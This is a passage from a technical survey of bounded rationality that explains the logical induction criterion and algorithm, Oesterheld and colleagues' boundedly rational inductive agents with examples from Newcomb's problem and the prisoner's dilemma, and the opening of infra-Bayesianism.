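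Oesterheld and colleagues therefore study agents that face a long series of decisions, and require only that they learn to choose well in the limit. These agents need not start by assigning equal probabilities to the possible digits of pi. Requiring success only in the limit makes the theory possible, but it provides no guidance at finite times. The log-loss bound holds at every moment, but for a reasoner that has to compute its predictions, it holds only relative to a limited set of competing predictors.

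## Logical induction

If norms only require a person to respect the logic she has worked out, she can be 99 per cent confident, for no reason, that a digit of pi she hasn't computed is a 7. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) proposed a norm that she breaks if she keeps doing this. The norm treats her credences as prices and requires that no reasonably fast trading strategy can make unlimited money from them.

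### A market in sentences

Each day the reasoner sets a price between 0 and 1 for every sentence of a formal language, such as the language of arithmetic. The price is the reasoner's credence in the sentence. At a price of 0.75, the reasoner will buy or sell any number of shares in the sentence for £0.75 each. A share is worth £1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. The sequence of prices must be computable.

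A deductive process, which is another program, keeps a growing list of theorems. On day $n$ the list might contain every theorem of Peano arithmetic that has a proof of at most $n$ characters. Good prices should reflect which sentences will later appear on the list.

A trader is a strategy for buying and selling shares. On day $n$ it must produce its order in time polynomial in $n$. The order gives the number of shares to buy or sell as a function of the prices through day $n$. This function must be continuous, so a slight change in price never makes the order jump. For example, a trader cannot switch from selling nothing to selling one share as soon as the price passes 0.5, but it can increase the amount it sells smoothly from zero at 0.5 to one share at 0.51.

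Most sentences are still unproved on any given day, so the value of a trader's shares is uncertain. Garrabrant and colleagues value them in every plausible world. A world assigns true or false to every sentence, and it is plausible on day $n$ if it respects "and", "or" and "not" and makes every theorem listed so far true. It may still contain contradictions that nobody has found. Let $T_i$ be the trade on day $i$, including the cash paid or received, and let $W(T_1 + \cdots + T_n)$ be the total value of the first $n$ trades in world $W$. The trader exploits the market if the set

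$$\{\,W(T_1 + \cdots + T_n) : n \ge 1,\ W \text{ plausible on day } n\,\}$$

has a lower bound but no upper bound. The logical induction criterion is that no polynomial-time trader exploits the market. A reasoner whose prices meet it is a logical inductor.

For example, suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at £0.50 for ever and a trader buys one share a day. If the sentence joins the list after ten days, the trader has risked £5. Each later purchase adds a guaranteed profit of £0.50, so the trader exploits the market.

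### How the criterion differs from the Dutch book condition

The criterion is weaker than the ordinary Dutch book condition in two ways. Traders must work in polynomial time, which formalizes Hacking's idea of excluding bookmakers who know too much logic. A limited loss also does not count against the reasoner, even if it was avoidable.

The criterion is stricter in another way, because a trader's profit doesn't have to be certain. Suppose the axioms neither prove nor refute a sentence, and its price falls towards 0. A trader buys one share when the price is below 1/2, another when it is below 1/4, another below 1/8, and so on. It never spends more than £1 in total, but the number of shares it holds grows without limit. If the sentence is false, the trader loses its £1, so this is not a Dutch book. But the sentence is always true in some plausible worlds, and there the trader's profit has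 no limit. A logical inductor's price for such a sentence must therefore settle above 0 and, by the same argument, below 1.

### Two prices that disagree

Let $A$ be the sentence "the $10^{100}$th decimal digit of pi is a 7" and $B$ the sentence "that digit is odd". Since $A$ implies $B$, $A$ should not cost more than $B$. Suppose the price of $A$ is 0.60 and the price of $B$ is 0.40. A trader sells one share of $A$ and buys one of $B$, which leaves it with £0.20 in cash. Its position is then worth:

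| World | Owed on $A$ | Received on $B$ | Total with the £0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both true | £1 | £1 | £0.20 |
| Only $B$ true | 0 | £1 | £1.20 |
| Neither true | 0 | 0 | £0.20 |
| Only $A$ true | £1 | 0 | −£0.80 |

Once "if $A$, then $B$" is on the list of theorems, the last row is no longer plausible. From then on the trader gains at least £0.20 a day without risk, and if the prices never changed, it would exploit the market. Suppose instead that they move to 0.52 and 0.48 the next day, and then to 0.50 each. The sure gain falls to £0.04 and then to nothing. The reasoner has lost a little money, which the criterion allows. (To be continuous, the trader's order would also have to shrink smoothly as the gap closed.)

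A trader can contribute by correcting one kind of inconsistency without predicting the digit itself, whereas each hypothesis in Solomonoff induction has to predict the data. Prices of 0.50 for both sentences are still poor, since a 7 should be much less likely than an odd digit, and other traders have to correct that.

### Finding prices that nobody can exploit

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computable logical inductor exists for every deductive process. Their algorithm pools all the traders into one firm and finds prices at which the firm cannot profit.

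1. **List the traders.** No program can tell in general whether another program always finishes in polynomial time. The algorithm therefore lists every pair of a program and a polynomial time limit, and a program that overruns its limit makes no trade that day. Every polynomial-time trader is somewhere on this list. Trader number $k$ starts on day $k$, so only finitely many trade on any one day.
2. **Cap their losses.** The algorithm makes copies of each trader with budgets of £1, £2, £3 and so on. It scales down any order that could take a copy's losses beyond its budget in some plausible world. A trader that exploits the market has limited losses, so at least one of its copies has a large enough budget to trade exactly as the original does.
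3. **Weight them.** The firm makes each trade of the copy of trader $k$ with budget $b$ at $2^{-(k+b)}$ of its size. At worst the firm loses $\sum_k \sum_b b\,2^{-(k+b)} = 2$ pounds. If any copy had unlimited profits, the firm's fixed share of them would eventually outweigh this £2, and the firm would exploit the market too.
4. **Set the prices.** The algorithm looks for prices at which the firm's order for the day gains almost nothing in any world.

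The last step seems circular, because the firm's order depends on the prices and the prices have to take account of the order. The solution is to imagine raising each price by the number of shares the firm would buy at the current prices, or lowering it by the number it would sell, while keeping it between 0 and 1. This adjustment is continuous, because the orders are. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, a continuous map from a cube to itself leaves at least one point where it is, so the adjustment leaves some set of prices unchanged.

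At those prices the firm buys a sentence only if its price is 1, and sells one only if its price is 0, because otherwise the adjustment would have moved the price. Neither trade can make a profit, since the firm either pays £1 for a share worth at most £1 or gives away a share that might be worth something. With one sentence and one trader who buys below 0.7 and sells above it, the fixed point is 0.7.

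An approximate fixed point is enough, so the algorithm searches through lists of fractions until it finds prices at which the firm can gain at most $2^{-n}$ pounds on day $n$ in any world. The firm's total gain therefore stays below £1 for ever, and no trader exploits the market.

### What follows from the criterion

The price of each sentence converges. If a price kept falling below 0.4 and rising above 0.6, a trader could buy one share each time it was low and sell it each time it was high. The trader would make at least £0.20 per cycle and never hold more than one share. Conditionalizing on theorems as they arrive does not guarantee convergence, since an unlucky order of proofs can push a credence up and down for ever.

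The limiting prices are coherent, meaning that every theorem has a price of 1 and, when A and B are incompatible, the price of "A or B" is the sum of their prices. No program can calculate such credences, so the daily prices only approach them. In 2012, Demski had already described an algorithm that achieves coherence in the limit. A reasoner could even get the theorems right in the limit by giving every sentence a price of 0 until someone proved it. A logical inductor is distinctive because its prices become reasonable before the proofs are found.

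Suppose a slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but no proof from the axioms covers every input at once. Running the program on input $n$ proves the sentence "the output for $n$ is 0, 1 or 2", though the run may take far longer than $n$ days. Garrabrant and colleagues show that the price of the $n$th sentence on day $n$ still approaches 1. Otherwise a trader could buy a share whenever the price was below 0.99, wait for the proof, and then buy the next one. The trader would gain at least £0.01 each time, and since exploitation has no deadline, the length of the wait doesn't matter. The result covers any sequence of theorems that a program can write down in polynomial time. Garrabrant and colleagues compare the inductor to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who might come to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved claims after verifying enough of the earlier ones.

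The prices also come to reflect relations between sentences. For example, the prices of "the output is 0", "the output is 1" and "the output is 2" will sum to about 1 on day $n$, even if nobody can tell which is true.

Let the $n$th sentence state that a very distant digit of pi is even, with the digit's position growing extremely fast as $n$ increases. Assume that no efficient method of selecting sentences from this sequence, even one that uses the market's prices, can find a selection in which the long-run proportion of true sentences differs from half. Then the price of the $n$th sentence on day $n$ approaches 0.5. If each sentence instead states that the digit is a 7, and the digits are equally unpredictable in that respect, the price approaches 0.1. A reasoner who kept pricing these sentences at 0.99 would lose money to a trader who sold them, since the trader would pay out on only about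 one in ten. The theorem connects the digits already computed with those still to come, but it assumes that the digits are unpredictable and doesn't prove it.

By a related theorem on calibration, if a program can efficiently write down a list of sentences that the axioms eventually settle, about 80 per cent of those priced at about 0.8 are true in the long run, provided that the proportion converges. It may not converge if the answers are correlated, and good forecasts can then look badly calibrated. Suppose the truth values come in blocks of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, and a single unpredictable digit decides each block. A price of 0.5 is right for every sentence, yet at the end of a long block of truths, about 90 per cent or more of the sentences so far may be true. If an efficient program can work out each answer before the next sentence comes up, the average error tends to zero even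 if the proportion doesn't converge.

The limiting prices can also make empirical predictions. Add symbols $b_1, b_2, \ldots$ to the language, about which the axioms say nothing, and let a string $x$ of 0s and 1s stand for the claim that these symbols are true or false in that pattern. Then

$$P_\infty(x) \ge C \cdot M(x),$$

where $P_\infty$ is the limiting price, $M$ is the Solomonoff prior (a universal semimeasure) and $C$ is a positive constant. The limiting prices therefore have a log-loss bound like that of Solomonoff induction. No such inequality holds in the other direction. $P_\infty$ gives positive probability to the complete and consistent extensions of Peano arithmetic taken together, and $M$ gives them none. This theorem is only about the limit, and on any actual day the prices are computable and have the weaknesses of every computable predictor.

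### Prices about the prices

A program calculates the prices, so sentences of arithmetic can describe them. An example is "the price of $A$ on day $n$ is above 0.7." As $n$ grows, this sentence's own price on day $n$ approaches 1 on days when the price of $A$ is clearly above 0.7 and 0 on days when it is clearly below, and the margin required can shrink over time.

The sentence "this sentence has a price below 0.5 on day $n$" raises the same problem as the night watchman, for whom every credence was wrong. If a trader could buy whenever the price was below 0.5 and sell otherwise, it would profit at any price. The continuity requirement excludes such traders. As $n$ grows, the price on day $n$ gets so close to 0.5 that no permitted trader can profit from which side it is on. If the threshold is 0.8, the price approaches 0.8 instead.

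These sentences are also a version of Putnam's diagonal sequence, so the reasoner must lose at least one bit on each. Its loss per sentence approaches one bit, which is the loss from assigning a probability of 0.5.

Garrabrant and colleagues also prove that the reasoner comes to trust its future prices. Its price for a sentence today is approximately its expectation of the price on a given later day. Roughly, on the supposition that it will later price a sentence above 0.95, it gives that sentence a probability of at least 0.95. There are exceptions for paradoxical sentences, where its future self will face the watchman's problem.

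The reasoner trusts its axioms in a similar way. If Peano arithmetic is consistent, then for any computable function $f$, however fast it grows, the price on day $n$ of "no proof of up to $f(n)$ symbols derives a contradiction from Peano arithmetic" approaches 1. A reasoner that assumed every theory was consistent until refuted would do as well here, but a logical inductor also learns to distrust inconsistent theories that a program can list efficiently, well before anyone finds the contradictions. The general claim that Peano arithmetic is consistent keeps a price strictly between 0 and 1, because the axioms neither prove nor disprove it.

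### Changing one's mind by thinking

Suppose the price of "the output is 0" rises from 0.4 to 0.6 overnight because a new trader has joined the firm, although no relevant theorem has appeared. Conditionalization cannot produce this change, because it changes credences only when the reasoner becomes certain of something new. The results of the night's calculations would not be new evidence for the reasoner that Bayesian theory describes, because that reasoner already knew the result of every calculation.

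Even when a theorem does appear, the algorithm calculates a new set of prices instead of deleting possibilities and scaling up the rest. In *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) concede that this way of updating is not very transparent and that a more principled account of it may exist.

Conditionalizing is still one acceptable way to take on a new axiom, though the criterion permits others. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that if $B$ is consistent with the axioms, the prices conditional on $B$ form a logical inductor for the axioms with $B$ added. The conditional price of $A$ is the price of "$A$ and $B$" divided by the price of $B$, capped at 1 because early prices might be 0.12 for "$A$ and $B$" and 0.01 for $B$.

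The philosopher Richard Jeffrey had already rejected strict conditionalization because of examples from perception. Someone who sees a piece of cloth by candlelight may become more confident that it is green without becoming certain of anything she could put into words. For such cases Jeffrey proposed that she change her credences in a list of exclusive possibilities $B_1, B_2, \ldots$ and keep her conditional credences:

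$$Cr_{\text{new}}(X) = \sum_i Cr_{\text{old}}(X \mid B_i)\,Cr_{\text{new}}(B_i).$$

Suppose the cloth is either green or blue, and her credence in green rises from 0.3 to 0.7. Her credence that it will sell tomorrow is 0.4 if it is green and 0.8 if it is blue. Her overall credence that it will sell tomorrow then falls from 0.68 to 0.52.

Jeffrey's later view, radical probabilism, does not require knowledge to rest on any certainties. It treats both this rule and conditionalization as suitable for some changes of belief but not others. It still requires a person's present credence to match her expectation of her future credence, as long as she expects to change her mind for good reasons and not, for example, because she will be drunk.

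Logical inductors approximately satisfy the same constraint, and their trust is also limited to a particular process. The theorem is about the prices that their program defines, so it gives no reason to trust what a damaged computer might display tomorrow.

Unlike a logical inductor, Jeffrey's reasoner obeys the probability axioms at every moment, so it is logically omniscient. This difference affects which bookmakers count. In Jeffrey's setting, we can naturally assume the bookmaker knows the person's current credences but not her future ones. A logical inductor's future prices follow from its program and the axioms of the theory it reasons about, so in principle anyone could work them out today. A bookmaker's knowledge therefore has to depend on how much it can compute.

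Updating through thought also helps with old evidence, such as the anomaly in Mercury's orbit. A trader that joins the firm late can find a pattern in facts that have been on the list for years, and its trades will then move the prices. Garrabrant and colleagues regard this as only a weak solution, because the algorithm finds new ideas by going through every possible strategy in turn. It explains little about how a scientist invents a theory.

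### The price of waiting for the limit

The criterion's most serious weakness is that it rules out nothing over any finite period. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor is still a logical inductor after any change to its prices on finitely many days. The criterion therefore allows the person who is 99 per cent confident of a 7 to stay that confident for any finite time.

The particular algorithm is only slightly more constrained than this. The firm's gains never reach £1 and its other trades lose at most £2, so the copy of trader $k$ with budget $b$ can gain at most $3 \cdot 2^{k+b}$ pounds. For the hundredth trader with a budget of £1, the limit is about £$7.6 \times 10^{30}$. A trader gaining £1 a day would take about $2 \times 10^{28}$ years to reach it. The prices may well improve much sooner, but the proof does not guarantee it. By comparison, Solomonoff's bound against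 a 100-bit program is about 100 bits.

A better algorithm could reduce these numbers, but no logical inductor for a theory like arithmetic has a computable deadline that works for every theorem. Suppose a program could calculate, for each sentence and each margin, a day after which the price would stay within that margin of 1 if the sentence was a theorem. Then another program could decide whether any sentence was a theorem. It would search for a proof and, at the same time, for a margin and a day after its deadline when the price was outside that margin. One search would always succeed, because the price of a sentence that is not a theorem settles below 1. But no program can decide whether every sentence of arithmetic is a theorem. The result does not rule out useful deadlines for narrower classes of sentences, and Garrabrant and colleagues leave open how far extra running time can speed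 up convergence.

A logical inductor for such a theory also cannot run in polynomial time, as the traders it has to resist do. If a program could calculate the prices that quickly, a trader could run it to check whether the day's paradoxical sentence had a price below 0.5, then order a fixed number of shares on the winning side. Because the number is fixed, the continuity requirement would not prevent this. By waiting for each bet to be settled before making the next, the trader would gain at least £0.50 a share and exploit the market. The published algorithm is far slower than this argument requires. It finds prices by brute force, and directly checking a single candidate list of prices involves going through every combination of true and false for the sentences traded.

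Garrabrant and colleagues reply that the fair comparison is with Solomonoff induction, which nobody can run either. Many practical statistical methods use its basic idea of combining many predictors and giving more weight to the accurate ones. Garrabrant and colleagues suggest testing whether something similar works for logic by choosing a narrow subject and a set of very fast traders, then finding roughly stable prices with standard approximation methods. It would take experiments to find out whether this produces good credences.

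The algorithm also gives its users no way to focus it on a particular question. Someone who wants to know whether Goldbach's conjecture is true, for example, cannot direct the algorithm's effort towards sentences that bear on the conjecture. *Logical Induction* speculates that a separate program could allocate this effort, consulting a partly trained inductor about which facts are likely to be related.

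### Which traders, and which bets?

Garrabrant and colleagues chose polynomial time mainly for mathematical convenience. They say the same construction works with traders limited to linear time, and that the resulting prices would be quicker to calculate but would miss more patterns. A regularity that takes about $n^3$ steps to detect on day $n$ might affect the prices with polynomial-time traders but not with linear-time ones. Nothing in the theory makes one of these reasoners more rational than the other, so the criterion is better understood as a family of norms, one for each class of traders.

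The bets are still useful despite this flexibility. Results about calibration, self-trust and the digits of pi all follow from a limit on traders' computing time, even though the limit is not defined in terms of any of them.

In *Plausibility and probability in deductive reasoning*, MacFie (2017) objects to bets on sentences that the axioms cannot settle, because such bets have no defined outcome. He considers only problems that some program can solve, such as whether a given number is prime. He fixes a limit on computing resources and a probability distribution over the questions, and ranks programs by the expected accuracy of their credences. This standard can be applied under a fixed resource limit, but someone must supply the distribution, and MacFie assumes that an analyst without computational limits compares the programs.

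The definition of exploitation partly answers his objection. Suppose the axioms prove "$A$ or $B$" but settle neither $A$ nor $B$, and that shares cost £0.20 and £0.30. A trader who buys ten of each pays £5, and once the theorem is on the list, the shares are worth at least £10 in every plausible world. No share will ever pay out, but the bet serves only to show that the prices are inconsistent.

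The objection is stronger against the argument that the price of an unsettled sentence must stay above 0. The trader in that argument profits only in worlds where the sentence is true, and nobody can ever show that the actual world is one of them. The same objection applies to the theorem about the Solomonoff prior, because the deductive process never reveals whether $b_1, b_2, \ldots$ are true. By contrast, the trader who buys low and sells high accumulates cash. The betting argument therefore supports convergence more strongly than it supports keeping an open mind about undecidable sentences.

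The criterion also doesn't cover how to act. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, recommends it for programs that can read each other's code and must decide whether to cooperate. A program could use the price of "the other program will cooperate" while still searching for a proof. But the other program's choice may depend on its own, so it must also predict what would happen if it acted differently. Garrabrant and colleagues give no guarantee for such predictions. When the axioms settle what a program will do, the price of any statement that it acts otherwise converges to 0, and prices conditional on that statement need not be sensible.

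## Learning to choose without logical omniscience

A logical inductor can estimate an option's value, but its estimates for options the agent never takes can stay wrong for ever. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* (Garrabrant, 2017) describes an agent that repeatedly chooses between 5 and 10 and receives the amount it chooses. The agent uses a logical inductor to estimate the value of each choice and takes the one with the higher estimate. Suppose one trader in the inductor's market starts with most of the money and bets that choosing 10 would bring nothing. These bets are void unless the agent chooses 10. They keep the estimate for 10 low, so the agent chooses 5 and the trader loses nothing. The trader can make the same bets the next day, and the agent may keep choosing 5 for ever.

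Some options are disastrous even if the agent rarely takes them, so trying each one at random now and then is unsafe. Oesterheld and colleagues instead propose a standard for choices that is defined without reference to the rewards untaken options would have given. They call an agent that meets it a boundedly rational inductive agent.

### Promises and tests

At each step $t$ the agent faces a finite list of options, chooses one and receives a reward $r_t$ between 0 and 1. The theory leaves the rewards of the other options undefined, not just unknown to the agent. The agent cares only about the current step's reward.

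With each choice, the agent estimates the reward $e_t$ it will receive. A hypothesis likewise consists of a recommended option and a promised reward $h_t$. In an interview with Filan (2023), Oesterheld compares hypotheses to ten people advising a chess novice, one of whom might recommend a knight move and put the chance of winning at 60 per cent. The standard is relative to a class of hypotheses, such as all programs that run within a given time limit.

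The agent must satisfy two conditions. One is that it does not overestimate its rewards on average in the long run:

$$\limsup_{T\to\infty}\ \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(e_t-r_t)\le 0.$$

The other condition, coverage, applies to every hypothesis in the class. The agent rejects a hypothesis at any step where the hypothesis promises more than the agent's own estimate. If this happens only finitely often, coverage requires nothing. If it happens infinitely often, the agent needs evidence against the hypothesis from a test set $M$, which is a set of steps at which the agent did what the hypothesis recommended. The hypothesis's record on these tests is

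$$\sum_{t\in M,\ t\le T}(r_t-h_t),$$

and at the steps $T$ where the agent rejects the hypothesis, this record must fall towards minus infinity.

Each condition is easy to satisfy alone. An agent that always estimates 0 never overestimates, and one that always estimates 1 never rejects anything, since no promise can exceed 1. Together, the conditions require the agent's estimates to keep up with every promise that proves reliable, and its rewards to keep up with its estimates.

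Following whichever hypothesis has earned the most in tests would be simpler, but it can favor a worse hypothesis that was tested on decisions with higher rewards. Suppose the agent is paid whatever number it picks from a list, which is sometimes 0.6 and 0.9 and sometimes 0.1 and 0.3. If it tests "take the larger number" only on the second list and "take the smaller number" only on the first, the worse policy earns 0.6 and the better one 0.3. Promises remove this bias because the agent compares what each hypothesis earns with what it promised for that particular list. "Take the larger number" can promise exactly 0.9 on the first list and 0.3 on the second, so no choice of tests will give it a bad record.

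### A digit of pi

The conditions yield sensible behaviour in a repeated version of Savage's bet. At each step $t$, one option pays the $2^t$-th binary digit of pi, and the other pays a fixed amount, which is 0.3 at some steps and 0.6 at others.

1. One hypothesis always recommends the fixed amount and promises exactly that. Its record is 0 on any set of tests, so the agent can reject it only finitely often. From some step on, the agent's estimate is at least the fixed amount.
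2. Another hypothesis always recommends the digit and promises 0.49. If the agent cannot predict these digits better than chance, the tests pay 0.5 on average, and the record rises by about 0.01 per test. The agent must therefore eventually estimate at least 0.49. The same argument works for 0.499 and every other number below 0.5.
3. In the long run the agent thus estimates at least 0.5 when the fixed amount is 0.3, and at least 0.6 when it is 0.6. Since it may not overestimate, its average reward has to be as high. The only way to achieve this is to take the digit when the alternative is 0.3 and refuse it when the alternative is 0.6, except on a vanishing share of steps.

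The agent has learned to value the digit at 1/2 without a prior over digits of pi. As with logical induction, the result assumes without proof that the digits are unpredictable.

### An option that pays only if refused

In the Simplified Adversarial Offer, a safe option gives a reward of 1/2. A contrary option gives a reward of 1 if the agent's program, run on this same problem, chooses the safe option, and 0 otherwise.

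Suppose a logically omniscient agent chooses deterministically and always takes the better option. It knows what its own program will do. If the program will take the safe option, the contrary option is worth 1, so the agent takes it. If the program will take the contrary option, that option is worth 0, so the agent takes the safe one. Either way the agent does the opposite of what it knew it would do, so no such agent can exist.

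A boundedly rational inductive agent has no such difficulty if it faces the offer repeatedly. The hypothesis that recommends the safe option and promises a reward of 1/2 is always right, so the agent must come to estimate at least 1/2 and to receive that much on average. Since the contrary option yields 0 whenever the agent takes it, the agent can reach that average only by taking the safe option on all but a vanishing share of steps. It must still run infinitely many tests of the hypothesis that promises 1 from the contrary option, but each test lowers that hypothesis's record by 1.

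This agent does poorly by the usual theory of learning to choose from experts, which measures regret, the amount by which an agent's reward falls short of the best fixed policy's in hindsight. Regret is calculated as if the contrary option would have given a reward of 1 every time the agent refused it, so the agent's regret is 1/2 per step. Alternating between the options halves the regret to 1/4, the lowest a deterministic agent can achieve, but also halves the agent's reward to 1/4 per step.

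Regret can fall to zero if the agent randomizes in a way the environment cannot predict. Oesterheld and colleagues do not want rationality to depend on having such a source of randomness, and they show that minimizing regret can still lower the agent's reward. In their example, a version of Newcomb's problem, the environment rewards an agent according to a prediction of its choice. Let $p$ be the probability that the agent takes option A. Option A gives a reward of $1/4 + p/2$, and option B gives $p/4$ more.

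| Probability of taking A | A pays | B pays | Average reward | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.625 | 0.5625 | 0.0625 |
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |

An agent that minimizes regret always takes B and ends up with a third of what it could have earned. Many reinforcement learning algorithms would have the same problem. Bell, Linsefors and colleagues prove in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* that an algorithm that learns a value for each action and keeps exploring can settle only on a policy whose every action is the best one given that policy. Here the only such policy is to take B every time.

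A deterministic inductive agent does better if the environment predicts its choices by running its program. Option A then yields 0.75 whenever the agent takes it and B yields 0.25, so the agent learns to take A. This requires the environment to predict the agent's tests as well as its usual choices. If it predicted only that the agent nearly always takes A, a rare test of B would yield about 1, and the agent could not justify rejecting a hypothesis that predicted 0.9 from B. Garrabrant found the same problem with agents that use a logical inductor and explore at random. The environment cannot predict when they will explore, so exploring teaches them to make a choice that yields less when the environment expects it.

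### What the agent is sure to earn

The argument about the safe option generalizes. Suppose that at each step, choosing some option guarantees a reward of at least $L_t$, and that a hypothesis in the class can identify this option and calculate $L_t$. Then in the long run the agent's average reward is at least the average of the $L_t$. This gives limited protection against Dutch books. An agent that can get 0.5 by declining a bet will accept bets that leave it with 0.4 less and less often, though it may still lose a lot while it learns.

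A similar theorem covers lotteries. If one option at each step is a lottery and a hypothesis can calculate its average payoff, the agent earns at least that average in the long run. The lottery may be truly random, or it may be a fixed sequence like the digits of pi, as long as no procedure within a given time limit can pick out in advance infinitely many steps on which the average payoff differs. That limit must cover the agent's own computations as well as those of the hypotheses, because the agent decides when to test each hypothesis. If it could tell which digits were 0, it could test the hypothesis only on those steps and reject it unfairly.

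These agents therefore learn to maximize expected reward where feasible, whereas standard decision theory assumes that agents already do so. But their credences need not be coherent. An agent's estimate concerns only the option it takes, and Oesterheld and colleagues leave open whether a stronger criterion could also produce the kind of coherence that logical inductors have.

### An auction among hypotheses

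Oesterheld and colleagues show that a computable agent can meet the criterion by constructing one that holds an auction at every step. Each hypothesis has a balance and receives a small allowance, such as $1/(n i^2)$ for hypothesis $i$ at each step $n > i$. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, or its whole balance if that is less. The agent follows the highest bidder's recommendation and uses the winning bid as its own estimate of the reward. The winner pays its bid and collects the reward.

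A hypothesis that exaggerates loses money when it wins and soon cannot afford to bid much. The agent rejects a hypothesis only when its balance is less than the reward it promises. Since each hypothesis receives an unlimited total allowance over time, one that is rejected infinitely often must have lost an unlimited amount in tests, as coverage requires. Balances never go below zero, so total winning bids can exceed total rewards by no more than the allowance paid out so far. With the allowance above, this limit is about 21 over the first million steps, and the average overestimation tends to zero.

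The auction takes much less computation than the logical induction algorithm, because the agent only has to compare bids, not search for a stable set of prices. If each hypothesis runs in time proportional to some function $g(t)$, the agent needs $g(t)$ multiplied by a factor that can grow arbitrarily slowly. The agent cannot avoid this factor altogether, by Putnam's diagonal argument applied to choices. If the agent were as fast as its hypotheses, one of them could run the agent's program, recommend an option that the agent was not going to choose, and promise 1. The agent would keep rejecting that hypothesis and could never test it.

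An agent can need little computation per step and still learn slowly. Suppose hypothesis 1 reliably delivers 0.4, hypothesis 100 reliably delivers 0.5 from a different option, and no other hypothesis ever wins. Hypothesis 100 cannot win until it has saved more than 0.4 from its allowance, which would take about $10^{1739}$ steps. If the allowance shrank like $1/\sqrt{n}$ instead of $1/n$, about four million steps would be enough. Both versions satisfy the criterion, which does not limit how long an agent may choose badly before it improves.

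### Two agents in a game

Agents that predict one another create problems like the Simplified Adversarial Offer. Suppose two inductive agents play the prisoner's dilemma at every step. Each gets 0.75 if both cooperate and 0.25 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 1 and the cooperator gets 0. Defecting guarantees an agent at least 0.25, so by the theorem on guaranteed payoffs it must earn at least that much on average.

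Oesterheld and colleagues prove that the criterion rules out very little else. If a pattern of play gives each player more than it could guarantee itself with a single fixed choice, then for any classes of hypotheses, some pair of inductive agents that consider those classes will play with frequencies arbitrarily close to that pattern. Game theorists call results of this kind folk theorems.

The proof for mutual cooperation works roughly as follows. Both agents always estimate 0.5, and they cooperate on nearly every step. On a small random share of steps, one agent tests hypotheses that promise more than 0.5 while the other defects. The tests yield at most 0.25, so all these hypotheses build up bad records. Neither agent tests defection while the other is cooperating, so neither discovers that doing so would yield 1.

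In the usual folk theorems, players cooperate because they fear losing future rewards, but inductive agents care only about the present step. Agents that minimize regret would learn to defect. Oesterheld and colleagues therefore present inductive agents as a possible model of cooperation between reasoners who play only once.

However, the proof relies on a loose definition of testing. A hypothesis that recommends cooperation and promises 0.7 would be right on nearly every step, since the agents are cooperating anyway. The agent may still reject it forever, because its test set can include only the steps on which the other player defects. A criterion that made agents count all the relevant evidence might allow fewer outcomes.

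The theorem shows that cooperation is possible but gives no reason to expect it. It also allows one player to exploit the other on 60 per cent of steps and cooperate on the rest, which gives the exploiter an average reward of 0.9 and the other player 0.3. Oesterheld told Filan that he worries more about games like this, where many outcomes are possible and favour different players, than about games with one obviously good outcome.

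### Dangerous tests and long plans

Coverage can require an agent to do something disastrous. Suppose a red button is always available and pressing it reduces every later reward to 0. One hypothesis recommends pressing the button and promises a reward of 1. An agent that estimates 0.9 from its usual activities rejects this hypothesis at every step, so coverage requires it to test the hypothesis eventually by pressing the button. Afterwards, the agent can still satisfy the criterion by lowering its estimates to 0, because the criterion considers only the rewards the agent receives, not those it lost.

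Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, prove a related result about agents that do care about the future. Suppose an agent is certain to approach the best performance achievable from its current position in every computable environment. If it cannot get near-perfect rewards forever, then with probability 1 it will either be destroyed or lose the ability to bring about its own destruction, which would usually mean losing most of its other abilities too. This happens because the agent has to keep trying everything. Cohen and colleagues suggest leaving exploration to a mentor who already knows the dangers. Their agent asks for help less and less often and in the long run does at least as well as the mentor, but it is not guaranteed to do better.

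Caring only about the present step is a serious restriction. In an example from Filan's interview, taking a blue box gives a high reward today but lowers the rewards for the next thousand days. Under the basic theory, the agent should take it.

An obvious extension is to let hypotheses bid for whole plans, but the auction then needs a rule for higher bids made partway through a plan. If the owner of a plan can refuse to sell, a hypothesis that becomes rich early can buy control of the distant future and keep better hypotheses out. *The Hyena problem in long-term planning* describes what can go wrong if the owner has to sell. Suppose a plan will pay 15 or 5, depending on a coin toss after the plan has begun. A sensible bidder should be willing to pay up to the average, 10. But if the coin lands heads, a rival can force a sale for slightly more than 10 and collect the 15. If it lands tails,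 the rival stays away and the first bidder gets 5. The plan is then worth only about 7.5 to the first bidder, and the agent may choose a plan worth 8 instead. Allowing bids that depend on the coin would solve this, but bidders would then have to track many details that do not affect which plan is best.

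## Infra-Bayesianism and imprecise hypotheses

A reasoner whose hypotheses are all false can become certain of one of them and act on it. Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel, who began publishing their theory of infra-Bayesianism in 2020, try to prevent this by allowing hypotheses to be incomplete. A hypothesis may consist of a few constraints, such as "every second symbol is a 1", and leave the rest of the world open. The theory represents it as the set of all probability distributions that satisfy the constraints. The reasoner rates each plan by its lowest expected reward under any distribution in the set, and chooses the plan with the highest rating.

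As Kosoy explained to Filan, in *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, a Bayesian with no correct hypothesis about one part of the world can also go wrong about parts it could have got right. Suppose a Bayesian has two hypotheses about a sequence of 0s and 1s:

| | Chance of a 1 at even positions | Chance of a 1 at odd positions |
|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis A | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Hypothesis B | 0.5 | 0.9 |
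| Truth | 0.6 | 1 |

A is exactly right about the even positions, which lowers its log loss by about 0.03 bits at each one. But B lowers its log loss by about 0.85 bits at each odd position, so the Bayesian becomes nearly certain of B and predicts the even positions worse than A does. The imprecise hypothesis "a 1 has probability 0.6 at even positions, and anything may happen at odd ones" is true.

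### Sets of probabilities

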